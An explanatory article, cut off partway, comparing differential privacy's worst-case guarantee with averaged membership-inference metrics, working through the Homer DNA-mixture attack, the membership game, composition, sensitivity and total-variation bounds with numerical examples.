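# Worst-case and average-case privacy: differential privacy compared with averaged membership-inference metrics

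## What are differential privacy and membership inference?

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on how an organisation publishes results computed from personal data. It limits how much any one person's record can change those results. In a membership inference attack, someone uses the published results to try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data. An organisation that meets the differential privacy condition limits the success of every such attack. According to NIST, the US standards institute, users of differential privacy include large technology companies and the US Census Bureau. In 2025, NIST finalised guidelines for judging the guarantees that software vendors offer.

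Here, a dataset is a list of n records, one for each person, such as a patient's age and diagnosis or a customer's purchases. A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes the dataset and publishes an output, such as a noisy count, a table of averages or all the parameters of a trained machine-learning model. Because it is randomised, it can give different outputs on the same dataset. The attacker sees the output, knows the record of one person (the target), and tries to determine whether the target was in the dataset.

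### Why membership can be a secret

An attacker who already has a person's record can still learn something new by finding out that the record is in a particular dataset. Smith and Ullman's lecture notes *Lower Bounds for Query Release* (2021) give the example of a study of diabetes patients whose dataset contains only demographic details. An attacker who knows a man's demographic details and discovers that he is in the dataset learns that he has diabetes.

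Geneticists long assumed that pooled figures hide the people behind them. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they do not. Their method uses positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each position a person carries a given variant on neither, one or both copies of the chromosome, which gives a frequency Y of 0, ½ or 1. Let M be the variant's frequency in the mixture and Pop its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The method computes

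|Y − Pop| − |Y − M|,

which is positive when the person lies closer to the mixture than to the population. One position proves next to nothing. Over some 500,000 positions the small shifts add up, and a standard statistical test separates contributors from everyone else.

The team tested the method on DNA they had mixed themselves in pools of 41 and 47 people, some diluted with the DNA of 184 others. They identified every person they tested for in these pools, with no false positives, even when a person supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA. In mixtures of only two people, the method also flagged close relatives of the contributors.

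A calculation from Smith and Ullman's notes shows why such an attack works. Suppose n people each answer k yes/no questions at random, with answers coded +1 and −1, and the mechanism publishes the exact average for each question. The attacker multiplies each of the target's answers by the published average for that question and adds up the products. If the target was not in the data, the sum centres on 0 with a standard deviation of √(k/n). If the target was in the data, it centres on k/n, because the target's own answers are part of every average. With 100 people and 100 questions, the two cases lie one standard deviation apart, so the attacker is often wrong. With 100 people and 10,000 questions, the sums centre on 0 and 100 with a standard deviation of about 10, so the attacker is almost never wrong.

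The discovery changed policy within months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, closed public access even to the aggregate genotype frequencies of the studies they funded, according to the introduction to *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009). Ten years after the discovery, NIH reopened the summaries of most studies. Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the agency knew of nobody who had used them to match a person to a study, apart from researchers proving that it could happen. NIH kept extra protection for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits. In a December notice on new access rules, NIH (2025) again listed genomic summaries among the data that typically need no access control, but named people with "unique attributes that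 increase the risk of re-identification" as a reason for caution.

### The membership game

To compare mechanisms, researchers turn the attacker's question into a game with a score. The version in common use goes back to Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*:

1. Draw n records independently from a population distribution, and run the mechanism on them.
2. Toss a fair coin.
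3. On heads, pick one of the n records at random as the target. On tails, draw a fresh record from the same distribution as the target.
4. Show the attacker the target and the output. The attacker also knows n and the distribution.
5. The attacker answers "in" or "out", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

The fresh record has to come from the same distribution as the members, so that only the mechanism's output can help the attacker tell them apart. Smith and Ullman illustrate the point with Framingham, a town in Massachusetts where a large share of the residents take part in a famous heart study. An attacker who answers "in" for anyone from Framingham and "out" for anyone else would do well without looking at the output, and the mechanism would not be at fault.

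Suppose that an attacker plays 1,000 rounds, with these results:

| | Answer "in" | Answer "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target was a member | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Target was a fresh record | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The accuracy is the share of right answers, (300 + 450)/1,000 = 75%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members whom the attacker calls members, 300/500 = 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members whom the attacker calls members, 50/500 = 10%. Yeom and colleagues call the difference TPR − FPR, here 0.5, the membership advantage. It is 0 for an attacker who guesses blindly and 1 for an attacker who is always right.

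A fair coin flatters the attacker. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the case of an epidemic, where the members are the patients in one hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. They therefore let the share of members, p, differ from one half. What then matters to the attacker is precision, the chance that an "in" is correct:

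precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

For the attacker in the table, this is 86% when p is one half. It drops to 40% when one candidate in ten is a member, so most of the people the attacker identifies as members were never in the data.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) conclude that published attacks on realistic models are a weak threat. They call an attack reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when the prior probability of membership, p, is 10%. An attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% meets this standard if it identifies at least about 17% of the members. They also argue that membership is usually deniable, because unless a dataset covers a whole population, someone outside it may share the details that the attacker knows. If it does cover the whole population, membership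 is no secret. The deniability argument is strongest when the attacker wants to infer a further attribute with certainty. It is weaker when membership itself is sensitive, as in the diabetes study, and an insurer or employer may act on a probability that has risen from 10% to 40%.

In 2017, Shokri and co-authors brought membership inference attacks to machine learning by exploiting classifiers' tendency to be more confident on their training examples. Yeom and colleagues found that a simpler test often did nearly as well. It guesses that an example was in the training set if the model's error on that example is small.

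### The differential privacy inequality

The condition that limits all these attacks is older than the Homer study. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed it under the name ε-indistinguishability. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one record, so that one person's record in the first gives way to another record in the second. A mechanism A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair D and D′ and every measurable set S of outputs,

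P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Swapping one record can raise the probability of any set of outputs to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Both datasets are fixed, and the probability comes only from the mechanism's random choices. The definition covers every set of outputs because the attacker may react to any output, and every pair of datasets that differ in one record because nobody knows beforehand which dataset will turn up. The 2006 definition had no δ, but the version with δ is the usual one for training neural networks.

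In some definitions, neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record instead. Replacing a record is one removal and one addition, so a mechanism that satisfies such a definition with parameter ε and δ = 0 satisfies the definition above with a parameter of at most 2ε.

A noisy count is the standard example of a mechanism that satisfies differential privacy. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients smoke. Replacing one record changes the count by at most 1. The hospital adds noise from the Laplace distribution, whose density at y is proportional to e^(−ε|y|). Shifting that density by 1 changes its value at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, so the inequality holds with δ = 0. Exact averages like those Homer and colleagues attacked fail for every ε if δ is 0, because a result that is certain for one dataset can be impossible for its neighbour.

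Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds to what an attacker can learn. In the journal version of their paper, Dwork and colleagues describe Alice, whom the attacker knows to be a smoker. A study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the attacker would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had not taken part in the study.

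How strict the condition is depends on ε. The following table gives the factor e^ε and, for an attacker who wrongly accuses only 1% of non-members, the largest share of members that the attacker can catch when δ = 0:

| ε | e^ε | Largest TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The first two caps are the false positive rate multiplied by e^ε. At ε = 8 that product is far above 100%, so the cap comes from applying the same inequality to the outputs on which the attacker answers "out", which gives TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR). At ε = 0.1 the attacker can hardly do better than chance. At ε = 8 the inequality still holds but rules out almost nothing. Budgets in use fall between these values. *Privacy-preserving verification of preprocessing in federated learning for genomic data*, a 2026 paper, reports that healthcare consortia typically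 set ε at 3 or less. At ε = 3 the cap in the table would be 20%.

The size of δ matters a great deal. Jayaraman and colleagues call it the failure probability and draw their bounds for δ = 0.00001. Dwork and colleagues warned about a mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Swapping one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, so this mechanism satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. For a hospital with 1,000 patients, a δ of 0.001 would permit exposing one patient on every run. Publishers therefore need a δ far below 1/n.

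### Total variation, supremum and expectation

The quantity 1/n in that example is a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. For instance, a mechanism that publishes either "high" or "low" might publish "high" with probability 0.6 on dataset D and 0.5 on the neighbouring dataset D′. The probabilities of "high" differ by 0.1, as do those of "low", so the total variation distance is 0.1. If D and D′ are equally likely, an attacker trying to tell which was used does best to answer D on "high" and D′ on "low", and is right 55% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the distance.

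For this pair, ε depends instead on the ratio of each output's probabilities on the two datasets. The larger ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, for "low", so ε = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22. If the probabilities of "high" change to 0.001 on D and 0 on D′, the total variation distance falls to 0.001 and the attacker's accuracy to barely above one half. But no finite ε satisfies the definition, because when "high" appears, the attacker knows for certain that the dataset was D.

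Researchers use a supremum or an expectation to combine the values for individual pairs into one number for a whole mechanism. The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest value that none of them exceeds; for a finite set, it is the largest number. The expectation is the mean, with each value weighted by its probability. If a room holds 99 people who are 170 cm tall and one who is 210 cm, the supremum of their heights is 210 cm and the mean is 170.4 cm. If the tallest person leaves, the supremum falls by 40 cm and the mean by 0.4 cm.

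With δ = 0, the smallest ε that a mechanism satisfies is the supremum of the log-ratio of output probabilities over all pairs of neighbouring datasets and all sets of outputs. The score in the membership game is instead an expectation over the random draw of the dataset, the choice of target, the coin and the mechanism's noise. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) gives the attacker the best possible strategy but still averages over datasets. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) draws the target from a deliberately selected pool of records and measures how much this helps the attacker compared with the "average-case game", where targets are random. Most of the dataset is still left to chance. A hospital that has to choose an ε, or decide that it needs none,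 must first decide whether the number should describe the worst dataset or the typical one.

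## What does differential privacy demand of every output set and every pair of datasets?

Differential privacy describes the worst dataset. This is easiest to see with everything moved to one side of the inequality. A mechanism A is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when

sup [ P(A(D) ∈ S) − e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) ] ≤ δ,

where the supremum runs over every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every measurable set S of outputs. One combination of D, D′ and S that exceeds δ breaks the guarantee, and no number of harmless combinations makes up for it.

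A mechanism satisfies the condition for many values of ε and δ, because a larger ε leaves less for δ to cover. Randomised response, an old survey method for embarrassing questions, is a simple case. In the version that Dwork and Roth (2014) describe in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, each respondent tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads the respondent tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A person whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. For the set S = {"yes"}, the expression in the supremum is 3/4 − e^ε/4, and no other set gives a larger positive value:

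| ε | e^ε | Smallest valid δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.69 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 1.10 | 3 | 0 |

At ε = 0, the smallest δ is the total variation distance between the two output distributions. The figures stay the same for a survey of 10,000 people who each toss their own coins, because the other 9,999 answers have the same distribution under D and D′. Every pair of neighbours is therefore equally easy to tell apart. In most mechanisms, some pairs are much easier to tell apart than others, and the supremum depends only on those pairs.

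### Only the mechanism's coins are random

Since D and D′ are fixed and the only randomness comes from the mechanism, the formula contains no data distribution. The guarantee therefore does not depend on guessing the distribution correctly, and it holds against an attacker with any side information, even one who knows every record but one.

A mechanism that uses no randomness cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores its data. Dwork and Roth sketch the argument. If a deterministic mechanism gives different outputs on two datasets, we can turn one dataset into the other by replacing one record at a time, and at some step the output must change. The datasets just before and after that step are neighbours. Let S contain only the output before the change. The mechanism's output falls in S with probability 1 on the first of these neighbours and 0 on the second, so the inequality becomes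 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which is false for every δ below 1. Aubinais and colleagues state this as a lemma about all deterministic procedures, though it needs an exception for those that give the same output on every dataset. The exact average of a million records therefore fails the definition, as the exact average of two does, even if it usually reveals little.

### Every set is a possible test

An attacker who has to decide between D and D′ needs a rule, and any fixed rule amounts to a set S: the outputs on which the attacker answers "D". Jayaraman and colleagues treat the decision as a statistical test with two kinds of error. P(A(D) ∈ S) is the rule's true positive rate and P(A(D′) ∈ S) its false positive rate, so the definition says

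TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

for every rule that anyone could devise, with any amount of computing power.

The requirement to cover every output set matters when a harmful output is rare. Suppose a hospital system publishes the word "done" in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the other run publishes the full record of the first patient on its list. Let D be the hospital's dataset and D′ the same dataset with another person in first place. The output "done" has probability 0.999 on both datasets, so the probabilities of any set that includes "done" differ by a ratio of at most 1.001. The system would therefore satisfy a definition that covered only sets with a probability of at least 1%, with δ = 0 and an ε of about 0.001.

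Now let S contain only the first patient's record. The mechanism outputs that record with probability 0.001 on D and 0 on D′, so it fails the full definition for every ε and every δ below 0.001. If 1,000 hospitals each ran the system once, the chance that at least one published a patient's record would be 63%.

Checking outputs one by one is enough when δ = 0 and the outputs form a discrete list, as Dwork and colleagues point out, because the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members. It is not enough when δ is above 0. Suppose δ is one in a million and the hospital's system stamps each leaked record with a random number between 1 and 1,000,000. Each stamped record has a probability of only one in a billion, so it meets the condition by itself. But the set of all stamped records has probability 0.001 on D and 0 on D′, which violates the condition.

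Dwork and Roth describe a "just a few" philosophy, which accepts exposing a few people if most are safe. They call it "not intrinsically without merit", because a society may weigh the harms against the benefits, but they note that the outliers whom a method fails to protect may be the people who need privacy most. The hospital system instead exposes whoever happens to be first on the list. Differential privacy with a very small δ is for publishers who find both kinds of exposure unacceptable.

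### Why the attacker's calculations do not help

If A is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is a function of the output alone, then publishing f(A(D)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private. An attacker therefore cannot weaken the guarantee by post-processing an output before testing it.

Dwork and Roth's proof takes one line. Choose any set S of values of f, and let T be the set of all outputs that f turns into a member of S. Then

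P(f(A(D)) ∈ S) = P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ T) + δ = e^ε · P(f(A(D′)) ∈ S) + δ.

The inequality in the middle is the definition applied to T. Because the attacker chooses f, T can be any set of outputs, so the proof requires the definition to hold for every such set. If f is randomized, the same argument works for each outcome of its randomness, and therefore for their average, as long as the randomness does not depend on the dataset.

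Differential privacy has to cover every output set because a weaker definition that covered only ranges, meaning sets of the form "the number lies between a and b", would allow a mechanism to reveal a secret. For example, a mechanism could hold one secret bit and publish a random even number below two million if the bit is 0, and a random odd number below two million if it is 1. Any range contains equally many even and odd numbers, give or take one, so its probabilities under the two bits differ by at most one in a million. The mechanism therefore satisfies the weaker definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, even though an attacker can learn the bit by checking whether the published number is even.

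Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so a hospital can round a noisy count or change a negative one to zero without any new privacy analysis. This covers only rounding done after the noisy count is produced. Dwork and Roth warn that computers also round numbers while generating the noise, which can make an output possible on D and impossible on D′. The mechanism then doesn't satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 for any finite ε.

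### Every pair, and why guarantees add up

Organisations seldom publish a single result. Let A₁ satisfy differential privacy with ε₁ and A₂ with ε₂, both with δ = 0 and with separate coins. Fix one neighbouring pair, D and D′. For any outputs r₁ and r₂,

P(A₁(D) = r₁) · P(A₂(D) = r₂) ≤ e^ε₁ · P(A₁(D′) = r₁) · e^ε₂ · P(A₂(D′) = r₂).

Publishing both results is therefore differentially private with ε₁ + ε₂. Densities replace probabilities when the outputs are continuous. Any nonzero δ values also add up.

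The proof multiplies two bounds for the same pair of datasets, which is possible because each bound covers every pair. If A₁ were safe only on one collection of datasets and A₂ only on another, the product would cover only the pairs that the collections share. An analyst may even choose A₂ after seeing r₁. The bound on A₂ still holds for D and D′, even if r₁ makes some datasets much more plausible. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that serve overlapping populations and publish without consulting each other. If each release is ε-differentially private, people who are patients at both hospitals have a joint guarantee of 2ε.

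Plain addition is pessimistic when there are many releases. For an output r, the privacy loss is ln(P(A(D) = r)/P(A(D′) = r)). With δ = 0 it never exceeds ε, but it is often smaller and can be negative. Dwork and Roth show that its mean over the mechanism's coins is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is about ε² when ε is small. Over k releases with the same ε, the total stays below

√(2k · ln(1/δ′)) · ε + k · ε(e^ε − 1)

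except with probability δ′, which the publisher can choose. In their example a man appears in 10,000 databases over his lifetime. To keep his total at 1, plain addition allows each database an ε of 1/10,000, while the sharper bound allows about 1/800 with δ′ = e^−32. The saving comes from averaging over the noise. There is still no averaging over datasets.

The requirement on every pair also extends the guarantee to groups. To compare datasets that differ in the records of a family of k people, we can replace those records one at a time. Each step changes the probability of any set by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The intermediate datasets mix old and new records and may be unlike any dataset ever collected, but the argument needs the bound to hold at every step.

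The same chain of replacements limits how small ε can usefully be. Any two datasets of n records are at most n replacements apart, so if ε is far below 1/n, the mechanism has almost the same output distribution on all of them, and its output is useless.

### Global sensitivity and the Laplace mechanism

To satisfy the definition for a numerical result f, a publisher has to know how far one record can move it. The global sensitivity of f is the largest such change over all neighbouring pairs:

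GS = max |f(D) − f(D′)|.

The Laplace mechanism extends the noisy count to any such f by publishing f(D) + Y, where the noise Y has density proportional to e^(−|y|/b) and scale b = GS/ε. Replacing one record shifts the output's density by at most GS. The density at any point therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(GS/b) = e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

If 1,000 incomes all lie between 0 and 1 million dollars, replacing one record changes their average by at most 1,000 dollars. At ε = 1, the noise therefore has a scale of 1,000 dollars and exceeds 3,000 dollars in about 5% of runs. Without an upper limit on income, the global sensitivity of the average is infinite, as Steinke and Ullman (2020) note in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*. A publisher can avoid this by capping every income at a fixed limit before averaging.

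The median is harder to release privately. If 501 of 1,001 people earn nothing and 500 earn 1 million dollars, the median is 0. If one of the 501 earned 1 million dollars instead, the median would be 1 million. The global sensitivity is therefore the whole range, and at ε = 1 the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of 1 million dollars, which is too much for the answer to be useful on any dataset.

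### Why the noise cannot simply fit the dataset

The local sensitivity of f at D is the largest change in f that replacing one record of D can cause. The global sensitivity is the maximum of the local sensitivities over all datasets. On most real datasets, replacing one record hardly moves the median, so its local sensitivity is small. Scaling noise to the local sensitivity of the dataset in hand does not guarantee differential privacy, though it would add much less noise. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) show why in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*.

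Five incomes are enough to see the problem:

| Dataset | Incomes in dollars | Median | Local sensitivity of the median | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1M | 0 | 0 | exactly 0 |
| D′ | 0, 0, 0, 1M, 1M | 0 | 1M | 0 plus noise with scale 1M/ε |

In D, no single replacement can shift the median, so the fitted noise is zero. In D′, raising one of the three zeros to 1 million moves the median to 1 million, so the fitted noise is very large. The two datasets are neighbours, and both have median 0. Let S contain only the output 0. The output falls in S with probability 1 on D, because no noise is added, and with probability 0 on D′, because noise from a continuous distribution is never exactly zero. An attacker who knows four of the incomes (0, 0, 0 and 1 million) and wonders whether the fifth is 0 or 1 million can therefore tell which with certainty.

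Nissim and colleagues' remedy is to let the noise vary only slowly from one dataset to the next. They replace the local sensitivity with the smooth sensitivity, which is the maximum, over all datasets D″, of

(local sensitivity at D″) · e^(−β · d),

where d is the number of records in which D and D″ differ. Between neighbours this quantity changes by a factor of at most e^β. Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε times the smooth sensitivity gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if β is at most ε/(2 ln(2/δ)).

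With ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, β is about 0.034. Dataset D in the table is one replacement away from a dataset with a local sensitivity of 1 million, so its smooth sensitivity is about 966,000. The noise scale is therefore 1.9 million, larger than the 1 million that global sensitivity requires. Smooth sensitivity can reduce the noise in larger datasets. If 1,000 people earn nothing and one earns 1 million dollars, it takes 499 replacements to reach a dataset where changing a single record can move the median by 1 million, and the noise scale falls to about 7 cents.

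Other mechanisms can also give more accurate answers when replacing one record barely changes the median. The exponential mechanism, which Dwork and Roth describe, can score each possible answer z by the number of records that would have to be replaced to make z the median. This count differs by at most 1 between neighbouring datasets, so publishing z with probability proportional to e^(−ε·count/2) satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. For the 1,001 incomes, every answer other than 0 needs 500 replacements, so at ε = 1, with answers in whole dollars, the mechanism almost always publishes 0. For the five incomes, it publishes a nearly random number on both D and D′. *Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy* (Durfee, 2025) uses a related idea to draw Laplace noise in proportion to local sensitivity, also with δ = 0, by building the distribution in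 pieces. Noise can therefore depend on the data, but the publisher has to account for neighbouring datasets as well as the actual one.

### Which datasets are pathological?

Aubinais and colleagues object that differential privacy gives "pathological" datasets, which the definition allows but a population would practically never produce, the same importance as natural ones. One example is a dataset with 999 incomes of 30,000 dollars and one of 1 million. The largest income is 1 million with that person in the data and 30,000 without. Another example is an empty dataset, if neighbours differ by the addition or removal of a record. Each of its neighbours contains one person, so the average income is that person's income. If neighbours differ by replacement, the number of records is fixed, so an empty dataset has no neighbours.

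The worst such pair determines ε, even if every other pair is harmless. In the example of the average of 1,000 incomes with a noise scale of 1,000 dollars, replacing an income of 30,000 with one of 60,000 moves the average by 30 dollars and changes the probability of any set by a factor of at most e^0.03, or about 3%. Replacing 0 with 1 million changes it by a factor of up to e, so the mechanism's ε is 1. It would still be 1 if nobody in the country earned more than 200,000 dollars, unless the publisher lowered the 1 million dollar limit on incomes. One extreme record is enough to produce the worst case for the average, whatever the other 999 records are, whereas the worst case for the median requires half of the incomes to be at each end of the range.

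A large ε is therefore ambiguous. Dwork and Roth note that a mechanism's failure to meet the definition at ε = 15 with δ = 0 proves only that some output is more than 3 million times as likely on one dataset as on a neighbour. That output may be very improbable and the datasets "terribly contrived", or the mechanism may publish the entire database.

Why not leave the contrived datasets out? The publisher would have to list them in advance, and the mechanism could then do anything on them, including printing them in full. Composition is the deeper obstacle. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2026), in *Differential Privacy from Axioms*, ask whether any materially different measure of privacy could work, even for data drawn at random from a distribution. They set four requirements:

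- Reordering the records or relabelling their possible values does not reduce privacy.
- A private algorithm never allows an attacker to recover almost the whole dataset.
- The loss from several releases grows more slowly than their number.
- With k times as much data, an algorithm for the same task can cut the loss by a factor of about k.

They prove that if an algorithm is private under any measure that meets all four, some differentially private algorithm solves the same statistical tasks with at most polynomially more data. With the best composition known, it needs roughly n² records in place of n. This is a strong argument that a definition with good composition cannot make many more tasks possible than differential privacy does. It is less reassuring for a hospital with 1,000 records, which might need about a million, and it does not make the hospital's original algorithm differentially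 private. The theorem also does not apply to several existing average-case definitions, because their losses grow in proportion to the number of releases.

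## What does an averaged membership-inference metric average over?

An average-case metric is defined over a population, whereas differential privacy is defined over pairs of datasets. Aubinais and colleagues analyse Yeom and colleagues' membership game with two adjustable parameters, the share ν of non-members and the weight λ on correct answers about members. The records z₁, …, zₙ are drawn independently from a distribution P, z₀ is a fresh draw from P, and θ is the mechanism's output. The attacker may know how the mechanism works and has unlimited computing power.

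The accuracy of an attack is

ν · (share of non-members called "out") + λ(1 − ν) · (share of members called "in").

An attacker who always answers "out" scores ν, one who always answers "in" scores λ(1 − ν), and one who is always right scores the sum of the two. Membership inference security (MIS) shows where the best possible attack falls between these marks:

MIS = (ν + λ(1 − ν) − best accuracy) / min(ν, λ(1 − ν)).

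The metric is 1 if no attack beats the better of always answering "member" and always answering "non-member", and 0 if the best attack never errs. In the balanced case, where ν = ½ and λ = 1, the formula simplifies to 2 · (1 − best accuracy).

An example with two people is small enough to work out by hand. Each has a record that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the mechanism publishes the exact sum. Suppose the target's record is a 1:

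| Published sum | Probability if the target is a member | Probability if the target is a fresh draw | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | "in" |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | either |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | "out" |

If the attacker answers "in" when the sum is 1 or 2, it identifies every member but also mislabels three in four non-members as members. The accuracy is 62.5%, and no other rule does better. The figures are the same for a target with a 0, so the MIS is 0.75.

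This mechanism hides nothing, since the sum of two such records determines both up to order. The MIS is high because a fresh draw matches a record in the dataset three times out of four, and the game counts that draw as a non-member. Yeom and colleagues chose this convention deliberately, because excluding such matches would let an attacker gain an advantage merely by knowing which records are common.

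If only one candidate in ten is a member, the MIS of the same mechanism rises to 1. A sum of 2 doubles the odds that a target with a 1 is a member, but those odds start at nine to one against, so the attacker can still do no better than always say "out". What follows uses the balanced case, which is the least favourable for the publisher because no other choice of ν and λ gives a lower MIS.

### From accuracy to total variation

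In the balanced case, Aubinais and colleagues' central quantity, Δ, is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the output and a training record, (θ, z₁), and that of the output and a fresh record, (θ, z₀).

Any attack amounts to a set B of pairs (output, target) on which the attacker answers "in". The paper assumes that the order of the records does not affect the mechanism, so z₁ can stand for whichever member the game picks. The accuracy is then

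½ · P((θ, z₀) ∉ B) + ½ · P((θ, z₁) ∈ B) = ½ + ½ · [P((θ, z₁) ∈ B) − P((θ, z₀) ∈ B)].

The bracket is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The best attacker chooses B to make it as large as possible, and its largest value is the total variation distance Δ. Hence

best accuracy = ½ + Δ/2, and MIS = 1 − Δ.

The best B contains the pairs that are at least as likely for a member as for a fresh draw.

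A second step shows what Δ averages. The attacker knows the target z, so B splits into one set of outputs, B_z, for each possible target. A fresh record is independent of θ and has the same distribution as z₁, which turns the bracket into

E_z [ P(θ ∈ B_z | z₁ = z) − P(θ ∈ B_z) ].

The attacker can choose each B_z separately, so the best choice for every z gives the best total:

Δ = E_z [ TV(distribution of θ, distribution of θ given z₁ = z) ].

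For each possible target, the formula compares the mechanism's outputs in general with its outputs when the target is in the data. In the two-person example, the distance is ¼ for either target, so Δ is ¼ and the best accuracy is ½ + ⅛, as the table showed. The output varies with the records as well as with the mechanism's noise, so MIS is a property of a mechanism and a population, not of a single trained model.

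### Where the expectations stand

Let D be the dataset (z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) and D′ the same dataset with a fresh z₁′ in first place. Written side by side, the two quantities are

- differential privacy: sup over D and D′, sup over S, of P(A(D) ∈ S) − e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S);
- Δ: expectation over z₁, sup over S, expectation over z₁′, z₂, …, zₙ, of P(A(D) ∈ S) − P(A(D′) ∈ S).

Both contain a supremum over output sets, so Δ allows for the best attack that anyone could devise. "Average-case" describes only the data.

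The order of the supremum and the expectation over the other records matters because the attacker must choose one S per target without knowing those records, so their variation acts as noise. If the attacker knew the other records, the expectation over them would move outside the supremum. This can only raise the value, because the attacker can always ignore the extra information.

A noisy count shows how large the effect is. A hospital counts the smokers among 1,000 patients drawn from a population in which one person in five smokes, and adds Laplace noise with ε = 1. The best possible difference between the true and false positive rates depends on what the attacker knows:

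| What the attacker knows | Best TPR − FPR |
|---|---|
| The target's record and the population | 0.010 |
| Also the other 999 records | 0.126 |
| Also the one person who would replace the target, where exactly one of the two smokes | 0.393 |

The top row is Δ. The bottom row is the total variation distance for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. For the Laplace mechanism, this distance is 1 − e^(−ε/2), as Ghazi and Issa (2023) show in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy*. The middle row lies between them because the attacker still has to guess who would have taken the target's place, and that person may have the same smoking habit as the target.

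Most of the protection in the top row comes from the other patients. The number of smokers varies from one sample of 1,000 to the next with a standard deviation of about 12.6, while the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4. If the hospital published the exact count, Δ would still be about 0.010, although no finite ε would hold. The other patients provide this protection only against an attacker who does not know how many of them smoke. The attacker in the middle row might be an employee with access to the rest of the register, or someone who subtracts last month's count from this month's after a single patient has changed.

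### Why the dataset cannot simply stay fixed

A hospital might prefer a figure for the dataset it holds. Aubinais and colleagues considered defining MIS that way and found that the definition degenerates. If the n records are fixed and the supremum runs over all attacks, one of those attacks is a lookup table of exactly these records. It answers "in" for every listed record and "out" for every other, without using the mechanism's output, and it is always right as long as a fresh draw never coincides with a listed record. Every mechanism would then have the worst possible score, including one that publishes a blank page. If the score were the true positive rate alone, an attacker could reach 100% by answering "in" for everyone.

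The averaged game avoids this because the attacker has to choose an attack before the records are drawn. Under differential privacy, the attacker may know both neighbouring datasets completely, but the secret is which of them the mechanism used, so a lookup table doesn't help.

*Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) sets this out as a game. The organiser fixes n − 1 records and two candidates for the last place, tosses a coin to choose between them, runs the mechanism, and shows the attacker everything except the result of the toss. This game is meaningful for any fixed data, so the degeneracy is a reason not to fix a single list in a membership game, but it does not count against worst-case definitions. The paper instead objects that the attacker in its fixed-data game, who knows every record but one, is often unrealistically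 strong.

### Averages over targets and over thresholds

Two more averages are common in membership metrics, and either can hide differences between people or between attackers.

Δ takes the supremum separately for each target, then averages over targets. The attacker can therefore adapt to each target, but the score combines them all. In the smoking example, the distance is about 0.025 for a target who smokes and 0.006 for one who does not, because smokers are rarer and move the count further from its mean. The average, weighted by population share, is 0.010. A Δ of 0.25 can mean a distance of 0.25 for everyone, as in the two-person sum. It can also come from a mechanism that publishes the full records of everyone in one district, home to a quarter of the population, and nothing about anyone else. The distance is then close to 1 for people in that district and close to 0 for the rest.

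Most practical attacks compute a score for each target, such as the model's error on the target's record, and answer "in" if the score passes a threshold. Each threshold gives one false positive rate and one true positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, from a threshold so strict that the attack calls nobody a member to one so lax that it calls everybody a member.

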